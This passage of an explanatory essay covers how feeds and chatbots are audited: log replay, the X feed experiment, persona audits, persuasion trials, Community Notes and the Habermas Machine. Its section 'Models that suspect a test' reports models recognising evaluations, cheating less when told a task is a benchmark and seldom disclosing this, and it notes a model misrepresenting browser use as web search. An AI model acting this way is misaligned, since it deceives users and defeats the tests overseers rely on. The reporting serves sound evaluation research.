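estimate = predicted reward of the new policy + average of [weight × (actual reward − predicted reward)]

Suppose the reward model predicts that 70% of the new chatbot's replies will get a thumbs-up, but the weighted records show that its predictions are ten percentage points too high. The combined estimate is then 60%, which is right on average if either the reward model or the weights are right. But the correction uses the weights, so it can be just as erratic when the old and new models differ a lot.

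Bhargava and colleagues also use comparisons to reduce the weights. If a person ranks several replies, it matters which replies the model listed, but not the order it listed them in. Their simulations had seven possible replies, which can appear in 5,040 orders. When people ranked all seven, the ordinary weights did worst of all the methods, while the improved method needed no weights. For a real language model, they suggest considering only the most frequent replies to each question, which in effect gives the generator a small pool of replies.

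### Replaying old conversations with a new model

OpenAI has used its logs more directly. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues cut off recorded ChatGPT conversations after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior, such as deceiving the user about tool use. This method doesn't need the weights because every reply comes from the new model.

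The researchers analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For three of those releases, they compared predicted rates of misbehavior with the rates after release. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation was 0.91, and most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate.

The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. It concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2. They traced most of their largest errors to differences between the test system and the live product, such as how tools worked, and less to changes in what people asked. Some of these errors may therefore be fixable.

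Replaying old conversations with a new model estimates what the chatbot will write next, but not how the person will react. An old record can't show what Nina would have asked if the new model had told her not to run, so a company can replay millions of conversations without learning whether any user changed their mind.

### How outsiders audit a feed

Researchers outside a company usually can't see its logs, so they can instead create scripted accounts that behave identically except in one respect. For example, one account could watch only left-wing videos and another only right-wing ones, and the researcher could then compare what the platform recommends to each. The researcher controls everything the accounts do, but the accounts have no opinions that the feed could change.

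Real users can also donate their data, either by exporting it or by installing software that records what they see. This shows what people actually encounter, though volunteers may be unusual. Whichever method researchers use, they can identify the same post in different feeds and count how often each group sees it.

Researchers also need a feed without ranking to find out what ranking adds. A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a person follows, with the newest first. Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's ranking with such a feed by asking people about individual tweets. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) had people use either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks and measured whether their opinions changed.

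### Seven weeks on X

The researchers recruited active American users of X through the polling company YouGov in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned each person to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it. The main sample contains the 4,965 people who completed the final survey.

Before the study, 76% of the participants had used X's default algorithmic feed and the rest had used the chronological feed, so the study contained two experiments. Among the 1,206 people who had used the chronological feed, about half switched to the algorithmic one. Among the 3,759 who had used the algorithmic feed, about half switched to the chronological one. The table shows the effect of each change in percentage points, compared with people who kept their old feed.

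| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritized issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Had a negative view of Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

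All the effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off were. The priorities in the second row included inflation, immigration and crime. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.04 to 0.21. The shift came mostly from Republicans and independents. Neither change had a detectable effect on which party people supported or how hostile they felt towards the other side.

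These figures include everyone assigned to a feed, even the roughly one in seven who said they had not stayed on it most of the time. The effects were similar for people who complied.

A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see on each feed. The algorithm made conservative posts about 20% more common and liberal posts about 3% more common. It also cut posts from news organizations by 58% and increased posts from political activists by 27%.

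Switching the algorithm off didn't reverse the shift. On the index of political attitudes, people who left the algorithmic feed moved 0.017 standard deviations in the conservative direction, whereas a full reversal would have moved them about 0.12 in the liberal direction. The reported p-value implies a confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06, so a reversal of that size is very unlikely.

Gauthier and colleagues think part of the explanation is whom people follow. The algorithm showed users posts from conservative activists, some users followed those activists, and the activists' posts then appeared in the chronological feed too. People who had used the algorithm for seven weeks had 60% more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had never switched it on. Someone who had used the algorithm for years would still see posts from many of the accounts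 it had suggested after turning it off.

The two groups may also have reacted differently because they already differed in other ways. Users who had chosen the chronological feed were older, more educated and more interested in news. Adjusting for such differences did not change the result, but the researchers couldn't adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as a desire for control.

### Why the Meta experiments found no effect

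The X results seem to conflict with a large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, in which academics working with Meta replaced people's ranked feeds with chronological ones. As Gauthier and colleagues recount, this changed the political content people saw and reduced their use of the platforms, but had no detectable effect on their political attitudes or polarization.

The Meta study switched an algorithm off for people who already used it. The same change on X had no effect either, so the two studies are compatible. The Meta study can't rule out that ranking had influenced people's opinions earlier, but it isn't evidence that ranking did so, since the platforms, the years and the kinds of posts they promoted all differed.

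A chronological feed is therefore not a fully neutral baseline. It removes the algorithm's influence on the order of today's posts, but not its past influence on which accounts the person follows. Similarly, turning off a chatbot's memory would stop it from using what Nina has told it, but she would keep any beliefs and habits she had already picked up from it.

### What could replace the chronological feed

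Despite this flaw, the chronological feed is useful because it has a simple rule, a pool of posts that people wrote, and real users who prefer it. A chatbot has no equivalent, because removing the model leaves no reply to study. Researchers therefore have to compare the model's reply with one from some other source.

| Baseline | What the comparison can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The same model without the user's profile or memory | What personalization changes | Faults in the replies everyone gets |
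| The previous model | What an update changes | Faults that both versions have |
| The same model's reply to a matched persona | Whether it treats different people differently | Whether either reply is right |
| A human expert's reply | Errors and omissions | What caused them |

The unpersonalized reply is closest to a chronological feed, since it removes one part of the system and leaves the rest in place. *The Personalization Trap* (2025) uses this baseline to test 15 language models on questions about emotional situations, with and without a user profile. It measures both accuracy and the flip rate, the share of answers that change when a profile is added. If adding a profile changes five answers out of a hundred from right to wrong and another five from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same but the flip rate is 10%.

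A flip may be an improvement, because the chatbot should give Nina different advice if her profile mentions an old cartilage injury. The comparison also can't detect faults unrelated to the profile, so a chatbot that tells everyone their knee will be fine would have a flip rate of zero.

Adding a profile also makes the prompt longer, which can affect the reply no matter whom the profile describes. To separate these effects, Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested mismatched profiles and long conversations with no profile, running the same 3,298 messages under each condition. Auditors who compared only replies with and without a profile could mistake the effect of extra text for an effect of the user's identity.

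### Comparing a model with its predecessor

The previous model is the easiest baseline for a company, which already has it running and knows how people use it. Its behavior can also be a good forecast of the new model's. When Williams and colleagues used a simulation to predict how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave, the simulation came closer than the previous model's rate in only 11 of 20 categories and was no better overall. It did better where behavior had changed most, coming closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates had changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

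But comparing each version only with the previous one can hide a slow drift. If each of ten updates made a chatbot agree with mistaken users one percentage point more often, each comparison would look reassuring, but the final version would be ten points worse than the original. A company can guard against this by keeping one old version as a permanent reference. Outsiders often can't, because companies withdraw old models.

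### The same question from twelve people

Matched personas are invented users who differ in one respect, such as age. Researchers can pose the same question as each persona and compare the replies, much as they would with scripted accounts on a feed. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) used a version of this method to study advice on quitting smoking.

The researchers posed as 12 people and asked six models four questions. The people were aged 16, 21, 40 or 68 and described themselves as novices, informed or experts. Each question began with a sentence or two about the person, for example that they were a 40-year-old lung specialist who secretly smoked. The researchers asked every question five times with special instructions and five times without, which produced 2,880 replies. A program then searched each reply for seven kinds of information,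 including prescription medication and withdrawal symptoms.

Every model mentioned prescription medication less often to teenagers than to older people. GPT-5.5 mentioned it in 22% of replies to teenagers and 88% of replies to people aged 40 or 68. Five of the six models also gave experts fewer facts than they gave novices. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave novices an average of 4.17 kinds of information and experts 2.74. The replies to experts may have left out basics that experts would be expected to know.

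However, the personas also differed in smoking history. The 40-year-old novice had smoked a pack a day for 15 years, while the teenage novice had only recently moved from vaping to cigarettes. Yousefi and colleagues therefore don't claim that age or expertise alone caused the differences.

Equal treatment is not always right, either. American regulators have not approved these medications for teenagers who want to quit smoking, and a US expert panel considers the evidence on treating adolescents insufficient. The researchers tested instructions telling the models to give everyone the same core facts, including the names of the drugs. The instructions narrowed the gap between teenagers and adults by 25 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. The audit can show that the replies became more alike, but someone who knows the medical evidence has to judge whether that was an improvement.

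How a persona's identity is conveyed can also change the result. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) compared stating a person's age outright with suggesting it through a name or an earlier conversation. On the AITA question set, the difference between users aged 18 to 34 and those over 54 was 0.013 when the user stated their age and −0.006 when the age came from a human-written conversation history. Both differences were small but statistically significant, and they had opposite signs. Auditors who used only one of these cues would have reached the wrong conclusion about the other.

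### When an expert's reply is the better baseline

An expert can catch mistakes that every version of a model makes for every user. The second experiment in *The Personalization Trap* partly does this by scoring the models' suggestions against an existing expert ranking of possible reactions. Yousefi and colleagues based their checklist on clinical guidance, but searching for key terms doesn't show whether a reply explains a drug correctly. They say people need to read and score the content.

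At five minutes each, reading 2,880 replies would take 240 hours. Having an expert answer each of the four questions once for each of the 12 people would be faster, because it would take only 48 replies. But experts disagree, and a doctor who reads two sentences about Nina has less information about her than a chatbot with months of her conversations, so an expert's reply is a better baseline for facts than for tone or personal priorities.

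In an audit of a personalized health chatbot, it is useful to compare the chatbot's reply with an unpersonalized one, which can show what the user's profile changed, and with an expert's, which can help judge whether the change was an improvement. Comparing replies to matched personas is more useful for finding differences in treatment, and comparing replies with the previous model's is more useful for deciding whether to release an update.

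### Collecting what real users see

Invented personas lack a real user's history. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025), researchers instead asked people to paste set questions into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts. They also showed ChatGPT users where to find their saved memories in the settings, so that they could copy and share them. The method resembles data donation from a feed, except that everyone asks the same questions, so the replies are comparable.

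*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) uses donated ChatGPT data to study ChatGPT's memory. ChatGPT can save a detail when the user asks it to, or when it infers that the detail may be useful later. Saved details can shape later answers, so someone who audits only the visible conversation may not know why two people got different answers.

Researchers who query a model through its programming interface (API) instead of using the product may study something that users never encounter. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) makes this point about benchmark scores and cites evidence that the same prompt can get different responses from real users' accounts than from a model with no memory. The six-model audit of smoking advice used APIs, so its results may not match what a teenager sees in an app.

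Williams and colleagues also repeated their simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to release them. Predictions based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave more, they were right 64% of the time. Outsiders can therefore get a rough warning from old public data, but a company can make considerably better predictions with its own data.

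### How much a conversation can change people's minds

To establish whether replies influence anyone, researchers can't just compare the replies; they need to assign people at random and measure their opinions afterwards. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues.

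Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Across the conditions tested, they moved ratings by an average of 9.4 points relative to the control group. The table shows how much various changes added.

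| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| A conversation with GPT-4.5 instead of a 200-word message from it | +3.60 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.50 |
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message from it | +2.94 |
| A reward model choosing the most persuasive of at least 12 drafts, for two Llama models | +2.32 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence instead of a basic prompt | +2.29 |
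| Ten times as much computation in training | +1.59 |
| Personalization | +0.43 |

To personalize the messages, the researchers gave some models the participant's initial rating and written reasons for it. For others, they used training or a reward model that also took in details such as age and party. No method added more than one point in any of the studies.

The unpersonalized reply can therefore be a poor baseline for measuring influence. An audit that compared only personalized and unpersonalized conversations would find an effect of about 0.4 points and miss most of the roughly nine-point effect that both kinds produced. A chatbot can influence millions of people with the same arguments, and comparing those users with one another would not reveal that influence.

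But the small figure may understate what personalization can do. A model in the unpersonalized group could still tailor its replies to what the participant wrote, which may account for part of the three-point advantage of a conversation over a fixed message. The profiles were also short, while a chatbot with memory may have months of intimate conversations to draw on. And the participants were paid to discuss politics with an unfamiliar system, rather than asking for advice from one they used every day.

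Other studies give mixed results. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) tested 407 people in a fictional scenario where an AI assistant argued against an expert's recommendation. Tailoring the argument to a person's interests or using a warm tone made it less persuasive, but combining the two made it more persuasive than their separate effects would suggest. The results also suggest that people tend to defer to an AI assistant over an expert even without personalization. *Tailored to you* cites earlier work in which messages personalized by ChatGPT had more influence on how much people were willing to pay or donate. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), which reviews such experiments, also describes the evidence as mixed and suggests that the type of decision and the contents of the profile may explain some of the variation.

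Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o on participants' opinions remained a month later. An audit that measures opinions only at the end of a conversation would therefore overstate the lasting change, and one that waits a month could miss much of the initial change.

Greater persuasiveness also tended to come with more false claims. When told to use facts and evidence, the newer GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time, compared with 78% under other instructions. The false claims were probably not what persuaded people, since telling a model to invent information did not make it significantly more persuasive. The more persuasive models made more claims, and more of them were wrong. Measuring influence without also measuring accuracy would not detect the increase in false claims.

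The X experiment suggests how to study memory over a longer period. Researchers could switch on a chatbot's memory for a random half of people who have never used it, and switch it off for a random half of people who have used it for months. If only switching it on had an effect, that would suggest that memory's effects persist after it is switched off.

### Random variation between replies

A language model generates text partly at random, so the same person can ask the same question twice and get different advice. Suppose a chatbot mentions medication in half of its replies, whoever asks. For two identical users, one reply would then mention medication and the other wouldn't half the time. An auditor who collected only one reply per person could easily mistake this random difference for discrimination.

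The flip rate has the same problem. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, two runs with the same prompt will differ in 18% of cases. To find out what a profile adds, researchers have to compare the flip rate with how often two runs without a profile differ.

Repeating each question helps, but detecting small differences takes many repetitions. If a model mentions medication in about half of its replies, an auditor needs roughly 100 replies per persona to have an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference, and about 10,000 to detect a two-point difference. Yousefi and colleagues asked each model four questions, five times each, for three teenage personas, which gave them 60 replies per model for teenagers. That is enough to establish a gap as large as the one between 22% and 88%, but not a gap of a few points.

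Developers can often set a model to choose the most likely token every time, which removes most of the variation in its replies. But the auditor then sees only one of the many replies that real users might get, and will almost never see a dangerous answer that appears once in a thousand conversations.

Feeds vary too, as new posts arrive and platforms experiment. But a feed audit gets far more data from each person than a chatbot audit, where a user who asks one question supplies one reply. In the X study, a browser extension collected 100 posts per feed from each participant, so the researchers could compare more than 268,000 posts from each type of feed.

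### Models that suspect a test

A chatbot can also behave differently because it detects an audit. The AI Security Institute, a British agency, tested unreleased models and reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The agency considers it increasingly important to track what these systems do in use, because developers can't yet guarantee that the systems will always behave as intended.

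Ordinary tests are easy to recognize. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behavior as real use or a test. It labeled at least 98.9% of the records from each traditional test as tests. These tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. It also labeled as tests 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of the simulated conversations, which began with real users' messages.

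Recognizing a test doesn't necessarily change what a model does. In Hsu and Arnesen (2026), *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, all six models studied behaved less safely in tests than in comparable real situations, whereas models trying to look good would be expected to behave more safely in tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but a correct description of the test's purpose improved its results and an incorrect one made them worse.

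A small experiment with a newer model fits this pattern. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% of attempts, while its predecessor's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The line revealed both that the task was a test and what it measured. The figures come from a single task, and peralice describes the post's results as very tentative.

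This is hard to correct for because models seldom mention their suspicions. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Anthropic has also looked for signs of suspicion inside its models, and in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, a recent model, it found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little indication of how much the model's behavior changed, or in which direction.

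Persona audits may be especially easy for a model to recognize, because real users rarely introduce themselves with details like "I am a 68-year-old retired pharmacist" before asking how to quit smoking. A model that detected a test for equal treatment could give every persona the same facts, then treat real users differently. An auditor could check for this by inserting the same question into conversations donated by real users and comparing the replies with those given to the personas.

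## Goals that concern a whole audience

Some targets concern what a whole audience sees, so no single user's rating can measure them. A platform may want people to encounter a variety of views and creators to have a fair chance of reaching those people. It may also want less hostility between groups and enough shared facts for people to argue about the same thing. A chatbot's replies could each pass an audit and still do harm together, for example by giving millions of people the same ideas.

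Suppose the council's report on the Mill Road bus lane contains ten findings. A newspaper article that covers four of them gives every reader the same four. If a chatbot picks four at random for each person, two people will have 1.6 findings in common on average. If it picks the four that matter most to each person, a driver and a bus passenger may have none in common. Both would have read only true statements, and both might rate their replies highly.

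### Variety in a feed and in a reply

One simple measure of a feed's variety is

V = 1 − Σ pₖ²

where pₖ is the share of posts that take stance k. V is the probability that two posts drawn at random from the feed take different stances, if the first goes back before the second draw. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*, sort news into five stances, from extreme left to extreme right. With two posts from each, a ten-post feed scores 0.8, the highest possible value. With eight moderate-left posts and two centrist ones, it scores 0.32.

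V covers what a feed shows, whereas D'Ignazi and colleagues measure what people click. In their model, a click makes an article more popular, and popular articles rank higher. Readers can also "highlight" an article, which resembles liking or sharing it. At the strongest setting, a click followed by a highlight counts as much as 101 ordinary clicks. The model can also personalize the ranking by ignoring reactions from other political camps. People with extreme views highlight more, so the articles they read rise in the ranking and moderates start to see those articles. In an experiment with human participants, combining personalization with a large reward for highlights led to more extreme and more polarized reading than a ranking with neither. The experiment did not measure whether anyone's opinions changed.

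V is much less informative for a chatbot, because a reply is one item and so its score is always zero. An auditor could instead count the arguments inside the reply, and a reply with one argument from each of the five stances would score 0.8. But while posts in a feed are usually written by people who hold those views, the chatbot writes all five arguments itself and can make one of them weak without changing the score.

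The auditor would also need to calculate V across users. If five camps are the same size and a chatbot tells each person what their own camp believes, the replies together have a V of 0.8, even though each person has seen only one view.

Fair reach for creators is also easier to define in a feed than in a chatbot's answers. Under one definition, equally good posts should get roughly equal exposure over time. This is hard to achieve because posts higher in a list get more clicks. If each place in a list of ten gets 1.2 times the clicks of the place below, the top post gets about five times as many as the bottom one, even if they are equally good. A ranker can compensate by rotating such posts. A chatbot that answers in its own words has no list positions to rotate, so fairness depends on whose work it draws on, whether it names those creators and whether readers visit their pages.

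### Do generators make people's ideas more alike?

Suppose 100 writers choose evenly among 20 plots, which gives a V of 0.95 across their stories. If half of them instead use plots from a chatbot that suggests one plot 60% of the time and another 40%, V falls to 0.83. Each writer may have a better story, but none of them can see the drop in V from their own conversation.

*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) reviews several studies which found that language models make people's writing or ideas more alike. Doshi and Hauser found that ideas from a language model improved individual stories but made them more similar to one another. Padmakumar and He found less variety among argumentative essays that people wrote with a model trained to follow instructions. Anderson and colleagues found that people who brainstormed with a model converged as a group, even though each felt more productive.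 Sourati and colleagues analyzed 880,000 texts and found that language models kept the core content but made the writing more uniform and less complex.

The effect may extend beyond style. In randomized trials reported in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), language models also influenced the views and judgements people expressed. Denton and colleagues speculate that people who get answers on demand may contribute less to shared sources of knowledge.

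The size of the effect is disputed. Many studies measure how similar texts are by turning each one into a vector and measuring the angle between vectors, but *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) argues that the result depends first on the texts' length. If a chatbot makes everyone's essays similar in length, the essays could look more alike even if their ideas are as varied as before. The controlled experiments are good evidence that people's responses become more alike within particular tasks, but weaker evidence that a whole society's thinking is narrowing.

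The goals of shared facts and varied stories are also in tension. Giving everyone the same answer about Mill Road would increase the facts they have in common, but similar uniformity in plots would make their stories duller. A developer who wants both has to decide for each request whether uniform responses are useful.

### How Community Notes rewards agreement across camps

The best-known use of bridging is Community Notes on X. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. When the program began in 2021 as Birdwatch, it recommended a note if at least 84% of the note's ratings were "helpful", so one large camp could get any note it liked recommended.

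Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the replacement. It predicts the rating that user u will give note n as

r̂ᵤₙ = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. The overall mean, μ, reflects how often raters approve of notes, and the rater's intercept, iᵤ, reflects how generous that rater is. fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, so their product is positive when both are on the same side. The note's intercept, iₙ, is the approval that remains after the model accounts for the other terms. X shows the note to everyone if iₙ is at least 0.40.

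Nobody tells the system which raters are left-wing or right-wing. It infers their positions from who tends to agree with whom, by choosing the values that minimize

Σ(r − r̂)² + 0.15 × (squared intercepts and mean) + 0.03 × (squared viewpoint terms)

The penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on viewpoints, so the model attributes approval to a shared viewpoint whenever possible. The table applies these penalties to three invented notes with twelve ratings each. It assumes μ is 0.3, all raters are equally generous, and right-leaning raters have a viewpoint of +1 and left-leaning raters −1.

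| Note | "Helpful" from the right | "Helpful" from the left | Overall | Viewpoint term, fₙ | Intercept, iₙ | Shown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated by one camp | 12 of 12 | No ratings | 100% | 0.58 | 0.12 | No |
| Partisan | 8 of 8 | 1 of 4 | 75% | 0.38 | 0.32 | No |
| Bridging | 6 of 8 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 0.00 | 0.44 | Yes |

The first note's ratings are 0.7 above the mean, which either the intercept or the viewpoint term could explain. The model penalizes the viewpoint term less, so that term accounts for five-sixths of the 0.7. For the other two notes, the intercept is close to what remains after subtracting μ from the midpoint between the camps' average ratings. That midpoint is 0.625 for the partisan note and 0.75 for the bridging note, although both received nine "helpful" ratings out of twelve. The old 84% rule would have recommended the first note and rejected the third.

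X has since added models and checks. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that a note's viewpoint term must now also lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The system still measures viewpoint on a single dimension, so a note that both left and right like could divide people by age or country without the formula detecting it.

Twitter's surveys suggest that the method chooses informative notes. In December 2021, people who saw a note chosen by this kind of algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading tweet than people who saw no note. For notes chosen by the 84% rule, the figure was 22%. Twitter used that survey to pick its algorithm, so the 41% is probably somewhat too high. In the next survey, the figure for the chosen algorithm was 26%. In live A/B tests, people who saw notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or retweet the posts.

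Agreement across camps doesn't guarantee accuracy, because both camps can share a mistake. But a study by Allen and colleagues found that 97% of the notes it examined on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate.

### Notes written by AI and judged by people

The bridging formula needs many people to rate the same text, but it doesn't depend on who wrote the text. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) therefore proposed letting both language models and people write notes, but having only people rate them. X admitted its first AI writer in September 2025. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) reports that a year later, the number of notes rated helpful each day had risen by 86%.

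Miller and colleagues work on Community Notes at SpaceXAI, which also built the largest AI writer. In June 2026, that writer proposed 41% of all notes and 52% of those rated helpful, but used only 22% of the ratings. Among posts with a helpful note, 42% had no note proposed by a person and 30% had none proposed by an AI.

The writer searches the web and X, then drafts up to three notes with each of two versions of Grok. One version had extra training on notes that raters had found helpful. Other models predict whether raters will approve of each draft, and these models reject most of the drafts. Of the 682,889 posts in its largest feed, the system drafted notes for 76,787, submitted notes for 8,981 and had notes rated helpful on 946. It also monitors the ratings and deletes notes that seem likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

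Real raters from both camps still judge the result, so a writer trained on predicted approval can't succeed by flattering one side. But both sides could approve a note that contains a mistake they find convincing. Miller and colleagues report how raters judged the notes but not how accurate the notes were.

An outside test breaks down approval by raters' political leaning. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts, using 108,169 ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, neutral raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human notes, and left-leaning raters gave them a similar advantage. Among right-leaning raters, the estimated advantage was only about 0.01. The AI notes therefore improved on human notes mostly for two of the three groups, which is a weaker result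 for bridging than the average suggests.

The AI notes reached "helpful" status 13% of the time, compared with 18% for human notes. But X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes tended to arrive later and received fewer ratings, with a median of 22 compared with 51 for human notes. When Li and Bakker kept only raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes had slightly higher helpfulness scores, 0.21 against 0.18. The difference in how often notes reached "helpful" status was then too small to distinguish from chance.

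Timing also affects whether reach is fair. By June 2026, SpaceXAI's writer was submitting first on 60% of the posts where both it and another writer proposed a note. Volunteers now face more of the disadvantage of submitting later, as Li and Bakker's AI writer had a few months earlier.

### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine writes statements that people with different opinions can endorse. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people will reach agreement if they deliberate rationally under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it with 5,734 people in Britain, mostly in groups of five.

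Each member of a group privately writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts many possible group statements, and a personalized reward model predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election and returns the top statements. Members rank these, criticize the winner, and then rank a new set of statements that takes their criticisms into account.

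Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The mediators were trained participants working for a bonus, not professionals. The machine's statements were longer, at 126 words against 105, but participants still endorsed them more after the researchers adjusted for length.

Deliberation with the machine also left groups less divided. The gap between the percentages on the two sides of a question grew by about eight points, so more groups leaned clearly one way. When people only read and rated each other's opinions, the gap didn't change. Groups also converged in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so mediation in general may explain the effect more than AI does.

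Critics worry that such a system will favor the majority. On average, the minority made up 29% of a group, and its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. In the statements written after the criticisms, the weight rose to 0.36. People's own positions still moved more often towards the majority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

The rule for combining preferences can change which statement wins. Suppose four people would score statement A at 9 and a fifth would score it at 1, while all five would score statement B at 6. An average favors A, by 7.4 to 6, but a rule that considers only the least satisfied person favors B. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, see this adjustable rule as an advantage because it makes the choice between majority and minority explicit. They also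 report that the simulated election contributed more than any other part of the system to the statements' popularity.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) recounts a deeper criticism from Volpe, who argues that optimizing for consensus may conflict with deliberation and that Habermas himself did not think discussion should be organized to reach consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that people can endorse a statement as a fair account of a disagreement that remains. The machine also doesn't check facts, so if a group shares a mistaken belief, it may write a polished statement that repeats the mistake.

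Participation is another limit. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a separate study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI ran it, especially if they were skeptical of AI. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies human attention as the bottleneck, since people must still read, write and return, and proposes AI representatives that deliberate for them. That would save time, but if people stopped reading the statements, nobody would notice a false consensus.

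### Making a feed less hostile

Other social goals don't need raters who agree. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) built one such goal into a ranker without X's cooperation in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, 1,256 Democrats and Republicans installed a browser extension that reordered their X feeds for a week. The detailed results are in the preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*.

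A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices. Posts with at least four of these features made up 10.6% of what people saw before the intervention. In one experiment, the extension moved these posts far down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91% compared with the control group. In the other, it added more of them, which raised exposure by 23%.

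Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Ratings rose by 2.11 degrees relative to the control group among participants who saw fewer hostile posts (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and fell by 2.48 degrees among those who saw more (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues equate each change to about three years of the long-term trend in American partisan hostility. The two results support each other, but both intervals nearly reach zero, and the researchers measured the effect only one day after the experiment.

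The study found no significant change in engagement. The group with fewer hostile posts reshared 0.46% of posts, compared with 0.74% in its control group. This difference could be due to chance in a study of this size, but a platform would care about it if it were real.

### Social goals in private conversation

Piccardi and colleagues' classifier classifies a post by its text, so a developer could run a similar one on a chatbot's replies, or penalize contempt towards a group during training. Reducing hostility is therefore an easier goal to carry over to generated content than bridging. To test the effect, a company could randomly assign volunteers to a chatbot with or without this penalty and ask them the same question about the other party a few weeks later.

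Hostile posts in a feed come from other people, but in a conversation with a chatbot the hostility often comes from the user. If a user complains that their brother-in-law votes for the wrong party and must be an idiot, the chatbot can avoid agreeing that people who vote that way are idiots. It is less clear whether the chatbot should also defend those voters, since the user may only want help getting through a family dinner.

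A private reply has only one reader, so a developer aiming for bridging could use predictions in place of ratings from people on different sides. Reward models like those in the Habermas Machine could estimate whether both a driver and a bus passenger would accept a reply about Mill Road as fair. Results from Community Notes suggest caution about such predictions. SpaceXAI's system submitted only notes that its models had classified as promising, yet on its largest feed only about one in ten posts that received such a note ended up with one rated helpful. Many of the others may have had too few ratings, but in a private conversation nobody from the other side would ever rate the reply.

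Some people would object to giving a chatbot goals that concern its whole audience. A feed has to divide limited attention among many creators, so its owner can't avoid decisions that affect other people. But someone who asks a chatbot a question in private has asked for help, and the provider has no mandate to improve their attitudes. The provider could also do this without their knowledge. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, 74% of participants noticed no effect on their experience, and the same method could make people more hostile as easily as less hostile.

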